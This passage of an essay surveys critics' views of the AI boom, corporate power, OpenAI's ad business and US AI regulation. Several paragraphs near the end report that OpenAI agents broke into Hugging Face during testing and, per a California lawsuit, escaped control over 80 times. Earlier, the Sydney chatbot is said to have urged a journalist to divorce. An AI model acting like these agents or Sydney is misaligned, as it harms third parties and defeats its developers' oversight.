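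In his prediction about the bubble, Marcus allowed that valuations "may go up before they fall", so almost nothing short of an endless boom could disprove it. He had been more specific about Oracle, calling the excitement over its deal with OpenAI "peak bubble" in September 2025. Oracle's shares had fallen by about 61% by 16 November 2026, according to *Game over, man?* (Marcus, 2026). He therefore identified Oracle's peak but missed the market's by about a year.

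Another of Marcus's forecasts did better. Raw Story's *This 'utter failure' from Trump could 'stun the world' in 2026* reports that he gave Politico Magazine a scenario for 2026 in which the bubble burst and the public turned against AI. But the magazine was collecting "black swan" events, which are unlikely by definition, so it isn't clear how likely he thought the scenario was.

In mid-November, Marcus concluded that the bubble was finally popping. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) conceded that high valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer than I expected". Three days later, in *Game over, man?*, he wondered whether enough "hopeful suckers" remained to buy shares in Anthropic, which was about to go public. Anthropic raised a record $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which was below the $2 trillion that people had talked about in May and exactly what Marcus had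 said the company would be lucky to get.

Marcus has predicted the AI industry's business problems much better than its investors' behavior. In August 2023 he argued that AI companies were all building much the same thing, so OpenAI would lose its lead, prices would collapse and profits would be hard to find. All of that looks right, at least for OpenAI. But he has repeatedly underestimated how long investors would keep funding these companies anyway. Those errors matter because someone who predicts a market peak every year will eventually be right.

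### Keen and Teare on how it ends

Keen has his own theory of the bubble, which has little to do with AI itself. A Keen On America episode with Teare, from 2025 or early 2026, presents AI as a trillion-dollar speculative bubble and one symptom of an American epidemic of speculation, alongside the Trump family's cryptocurrency ventures and online sports betting. Keen compares the period to the 1920s. He guarantees that the boom will end and that the ending "won't be pretty", and says he is betting on it. He doesn't say when, so nothing that has happened yet could prove him wrong. Widespread speculation also doesn't show whether a particular data centre will earn back its cost.

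Teare agrees that there will be corrections but expects them to be temporary setbacks in a "systemic uplift". The notes also include an unattributed argument, which fits Teare's side, that real revenue supports this boom. The evidence given is Nvidia's revenue of $130.5 billion in a year, up 114%. But that revenue is other companies' spending, so it shows that they are buying chips, not whether the chips make them any money. Nvidia also helped to fund OpenAI, which needs its chips, so some of the money has returned to Nvidia.

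Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Demand is still growing fast, but it comes from the companies whose judgement is in question.

Teare's case is stronger if it rests on what customers pay for AI itself. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 77% in a year, and Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times what it had been a year before. Long Yue (龙玥), in *"AI空头"思考*, reports a podcast conversation in which Marcus said that the price of a given amount of model output had fallen by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in two or three years. If revenue rose while prices fell that much, customers must be using vastly more.

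Rising revenue still doesn't guarantee a good return. On the same podcast, the investor Jim Chanos, who is known for betting against overpriced companies, said that the big cloud companies' returns on new investment peaked in 2024. If the decline continues, he expects them to fall below the cost of capital by the middle of 2027, whereas Keen's guarantee included no date.

The economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the rising stock market. He calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". So Teare's uplift has barely reached the wider economy, and most of what has would disappear in a crash. But losing 0.6% of GDP would be much milder than 1929. The losses would have to spread to lenders to cause an ending as bad as the one Keen expects, and in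 November Marcus was already passing on reports that banks were dumping their AI loans.

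## Corporate power and regulation

A market crash would cost AI investors a lot of money, but it wouldn't settle who pays for the harm AI does or who controls the systems that remain. Marcus, Hao, and Bender and Hanna all criticized the power of AI companies on Keen's show. Their complaints overlap but lead to different remedies, some of which interfere with each other.

### Three complaints about the companies

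In episode 2190, Marcus complained that billionaires such as Altman are building AI that works for them and not for the rest of us. The notes in Keen On America include no remedies.

The book he was promoting, *Taming Silicon Valley*, is more specific. An extract from it, *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate* (Marcus, 2024), describes the damage as externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction. If a criminal uses a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping, the victim's family pays rather than the company that made the software, so the company has little financial reason to prevent the next one.

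Marcus told Hendrix that the companies used to behave better. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 12 hours for producing Nazi slogans. After ChatGPT became popular, Microsoft's chatbot Sydney told a *New York Times* journalist that it loved him and wanted him to get a divorce, and Microsoft patched it and kept it running. The timing fits Marcus's view that the prospect of money lowered the company's standards, but two incidents are a small sample, and Tay's slogans were arguably worse than Sydney's declaration of love.

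By Marcus's rough count, the book makes 11 proposals. He wants companies to disclose their training data, test a system's risks and benefits before releasing it widely, and accept liability for harm. He also wants stronger privacy protection, tax incentives for socially useful AI, and public research into kinds of AI that the industry neglects. He says readers can help by boycotting generative AI made without paying the artists and writers whose work it uses.

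He mainly proposes a federal agency for AI, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether new medicines may go on sale. He argues that senators can't write a law for each new AI model, just as they don't study the trial data for each drug. He didn't expect Congress to create the agency soon.

Hao criticises how the industry gets what it needs. According to Keen On America's notes for her June 2025 episode, she compares OpenAI to the East India Company, the British trading company that came to rule much of India and presented its pursuit of profit as a civilising mission. In her view, OpenAI's promise to benefit all humanity serves the same purpose.

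The notes give most detail on energy and water. They cite a McKinsey estimate that the world's grids must add two to six times California's annual electricity consumption to support AI. They also mention coal plants that stay open past their planned retirement, new methane turbines in working-class communities, and data centres that use public drinking water in drought-prone places. They are much vaguer about labour and data, charging in general terms that the industry exploits workers and extracts data from communities around the world.

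Hao also argues that the damage was avoidable, because researchers were already developing smaller models on carefully chosen data when OpenAI chose to scale up. This argument holds only if smaller models could have done the same work, or if the larger models' extra abilities weren't worth the damage. The notes contain no evidence for either.

Her most encouraging example is Chile, where residents stalled Google's data centres for five years. It supports her claim that resistance can work, but it is also a reason to be careful about comparing AI companies to colonial empires. The East India Company had its own army and collected taxes, whereas Google had to wait while local people objected.

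According to Keen On America, Bender and Hanna object that AI is a political project because companies design it to replace workers and centralise power. They also claim that AI can't really replace workers because its output is "mid" or "janky". These claims are in tension, but both can hold if employers will accept worse work when it is cheap enough. Workers would then lose their jobs and customers would get a worse service, so the warning doesn't depend on the technology being good. The warning becomes weaker as the technology improves, since customers may then prefer the machine.

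Their answer is technology that communities control. One example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that makes language tools for Māori communities. The people who use the tools also help decide what they are for.

### Where the remedies conflict

Marcus has since co-written the best objection to the agency he proposed. Sonnenfeld, Marcus and Henriques (2026) argue in *The U.S. has 1,200 AI bills and no good test* that mandatory approval of the most advanced models would give the four or five firms that can afford the process more protection from competitors. They add that no federal agency can evaluate such models yet, and that users could switch to open-source ones.

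The same article says Marcus proposed an FDA-like system to the Senate in 2023 and acknowledges that someone might devise a better version, so he may not have given up on the idea. The version the article favours covers only two dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks.

In his book, Marcus quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who pointed out that sandwich shops and hairdressers face far more regulation than AI companies and still open by the tens of thousands. That is a good answer to people who say any regulation would kill small firms, but not to the worry about approval, because a sandwich shop doesn't have to prove to a federal agency that each new sandwich is safe. Drug companies do have to prove this for each new drug, and the cost favours large companies.

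Local resistance has a different weakness, because a company that can't build in one town can build in another. Sonnenfeld and colleagues say the same of state bans on AI models, and the point applies at least as well to data centres. The second town may be poorer and have weaker rules. Hao's answer is collective action along the whole supply chain, which would leave companies fewer places to go but is much harder to organise. Still, people near a proposed data centre have good reason to protect their water even if the world's total consumption stays the same.

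Community technology avoids both problems because it doesn't require passing a new law or beating Google. For the same reason, it does little to restrain companies. For example, a Māori speaker who uses a community's language tool can still lose a job to a chatbot.

The remedies can also undermine one another. An approval system strict enough to restrain OpenAI could end a small community project, and a federal certificate of safety would help OpenAI sell its models, which would increase demand for the data centres that Hao's communities are fighting. The first conflict is easier to fix, because rules can be limited to large developers. The main duties in California's SB 53, a law on the transparency of advanced AI, apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue whose models take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Such a threshold doesn't help with the second conflict,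 because residents' objections to a data centre have little to do with whether its models have passed a safety test.

### OpenAI and its users' data

In the September 2024 interview with Hendrix, Marcus guessed that OpenAI would earn less from businesses than it hoped and would turn into a surveillance company, perhaps selling personal data to governments. He had little evidence beyond Altman's investment in a webcam company and the appointment of Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, to OpenAI's board.

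In the 2025 GPT-5 conversation, Marcus predicted something closer to ordinary advertising. According to Keen On America, he expected OpenAI to make money from what people tell ChatGPT, much as Facebook had from its users. The notes to Hao's episode had already listed surveillance-based advertising as one of OpenAI's options.

OpenAI began testing ads on 9 February 2026 for American adults on its free plan and low-cost Go plan. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and earlier responses to ads. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks, and ads do not appear near conversations about health or politics. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* adds that users can turn personalisation off and the company never sells their data to advertisers.

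That last promise is weaker than it sounds, because a company that sells advertising can keep its users' data and charge advertisers to reach the people it picks out. *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) paraphrases OpenAI's position as "we will lease it in aggregate and target you personally".

Within three months, OpenAI was also collecting data from advertisers. PPC Land (2026) reports that under the American privacy policy of 30 April, the company may receive records of what users buy, which help it work out whether an ad led to a sale. It may also share limited data with marketing partners to promote its own products on other sites. According to EMARKETER's *OpenAI expands user data sharing as ChatGPT ad ambitions grow*, a spokesperson said the shared data could include cookie or device identifiers for users who hadn't opted out, but not their conversations.

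OpenAI's advertising business grew quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put annualised advertising revenue at $1 billion by the end of August. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* announced that more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system, which would now cover 89 countries.

Marcus was right that OpenAI would start to profit from what its users tell it. His reason for expecting this was wrong, or at least incomplete, because OpenAI's sales to businesses more than doubled in a year while it was building the advertising business. The $1 billion advertising figure is only about 2% of OpenAI's annualised revenue. PPC Land reports an internal target of $2.4 billion from advertising in 2026, and to reach it OpenAI would have to earn more than five times its August rate for the rest of the year. OpenAI has adopted Facebook's method but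 doesn't yet depend on it as Facebook does. Nothing in the advertising programme involves selling data to governments, which was the darkest part of the 2024 guess.

### Keen's arguments with Teare

Keen's views on power and regulation are clearest in his arguments with Teare. A full transcript of their conversation on 15 February 2025 includes Keen's questions. That week, US Vice President J.D. Vance had told an AI summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Teare called the speech "a breath of fresh air".

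In Keen On America (2025), Keen asked why someone as self-interested as Vance would want Europe to develop AI at all, when American companies could dominate it as they had social media. Teare, who admired Vance's speech, conceded that Vance didn't expect any European company to compete and was really telling Europe to open up so that American firms could sell there.

Teare said that everyone was getting in line with a new zeitgeist in which technology and AI were good. Keen replied that this had always been the zeitgeist in Palo Alto, where Teare was speaking, and that universities and book publishers leaned the other way. He also asked how a self-described progressive with a past in left-wing communist activism had come to be on board with Vance.

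Keen pressed less hard on regulation itself. He mentioned that the EU had dropped its AI liability directive after the speech, but he didn't ask what Europeans had lost. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation, which is close to what Marcus wants in America. Later Keen asked whether the days of Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, were over, and whether this was the end of "regulatory capture". The term normally means that an industry controls its regulator, but Khan was known for taking on the big technology companies, so Keen seems to have meant heavy regulation. If so, he conceded a good deal to Teare's side.

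Keen was tougher in June 2025, when he and Teare discussed who would own the wealth that AI creates. Teare expected AI to make production much cheaper, after which either a few owners would take everything or everyone would prosper. One of his hopeful examples was Worldcoin, Altman's project to give people cryptocurrency in return for scans of their irises. In *Everything Is Possible, Nothing Is Inevitable*, Keen calls the scheme "chilling" and Silicon Valley's promises of abundance "largely self-serving fantasy".

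The two men agreed more than Keen's tone suggests. Both thought that private companies would keep the proceeds unless someone intervened. Keen denied that there was a fork in the road, but he also asked for "concrete mechanisms" to redistribute the wealth, though he proposed none himself. Such mechanisms would be a way of taking the better path.

He came closer to doing so around mid-2026. According to Keen in *Payback's a Bitch, Baby!*, the US Commerce Department had told OpenAI and Anthropic that they needed its approval for the customers of their most advanced models, under a supposedly voluntary arrangement. Teare thought the companies had brought this on themselves because Altman and Amodei had exaggerated the dangers of their products to win rules that would keep competitors out, and the government had then taken more control than they wanted.

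Keen was more interested in a rumour from David Sacks, the investor and former White House AI adviser, that OpenAI had offered the government a 50% stake in a sovereign wealth fund. He noted that the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders also liked the idea, and suggested that public investment in AI might not be so bad. It would at least be the kind of mechanism he had asked for a year earlier. But a government that owned part of OpenAI would profit when the company did, which could make it a more lenient regulator.

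Teare's suspicion about warnings of danger had also come up in an episode with the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt. She argued that "doomers" such as Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, were behind an organised "Panic Campaign" against AI. Teare devoted his newsletter to her argument. Keen wrote in the notes to Keen On America that he was "not so sure", but after she joined the conversation he admitted that her analysis "isn't entirely absurd".

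Marcus had made a related accusation in *Taming Silicon Valley*, where he wrote that talk of imminent doom makes AI sound smarter than it is, raises share prices and distracts from harms already happening. There is probably some truth in this. But a warning given for selfish reasons can still be correct, so questioning people's motives is no substitute for looking at what the systems do. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This made it harder to dismiss the loss of control over AI as a marketing story.

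### State bills, a lawsuit and a new Congress

The Fortune article that Marcus wrote with Sonnenfeld and Henriques in May 2026 is his fullest recent statement on regulation, though readers can't tell which parts are his. It reports that state legislatures introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted just under 150. The Institute for Family Studies cites a slightly lower count of 1,136 bills, of which 136 became law and only 26 directly regulated AI companies. The pace has picked up since, with more than 1,500 bills under consideration by June, according to Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026).

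Sonnenfeld and colleagues propose a test in three stages:

1. Replace "AI" with "software" in the bill. If existing law already covers the harm, the state should issue guidance instead of a new law.
2. If it doesn't, weigh the bill's effects on harm, national security, innovation and competition.
3. Check that the bill targets whoever can prevent the harm, that the harm wouldn't simply move elsewhere, that legislators can revise the rules, and that an agency can enforce them.

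Bills against election deepfakes and AI-generated images of child abuse do well on this test. Many bills on automated hiring fail at the first stage because discrimination is already illegal. This is a change of emphasis from 2024, when Marcus told Hendrix that existing law left many gaps, but the two positions are compatible if the gaps are in other areas.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November, is a good test of the argument. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, including in the Hugging Face attack. Bonta wants damages and a court order to stop the risky activity. OpenAI replied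 that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

The suit supports the first stage of the test, because Bonta didn't need a new AI law to bring it. But he brought it four months after the attack, and the court hasn't decided whether a law against public nuisances covers runaway software. Existing law may be enough to compensate people after an incident but do little to prevent the next one.

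The Hugging Face attack also counts against the article's criticism of SB 53. Sonnenfeld and colleagues argue that the law should not place its duties on developers, because catastrophic harm arises mainly when customers use a model. But the attack happened while OpenAI was still testing its agents, so only OpenAI could have prevented it. An agency that only approved finished models would also have acted too late. Marcus's comparison with the FDA is stronger here than the article's objections to it, because the FDA also supervises trials of drugs not yet on sale.

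President Trump has tried to limit state regulation of AI. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and tied broadband funding to a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In the summer of 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Six months after the order, Fortune (2026) found that states were increasingly going against Trump's warnings, with rules on children's use of chatbots, employers' use of AI and the prevention of catastrophes.

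When California sued, a comprehensive AI bill was still pending in Congress, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic. The midterm elections have improved the chances of legislation. Democrats won both houses and take control in January 2027, and the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. A bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. It would also have to overcome skepticism about regulation. Teare suspects that the largest companies want it to keep competitors out, and Marcus warns in a co-written article that heavier regulation tends to entrench them.
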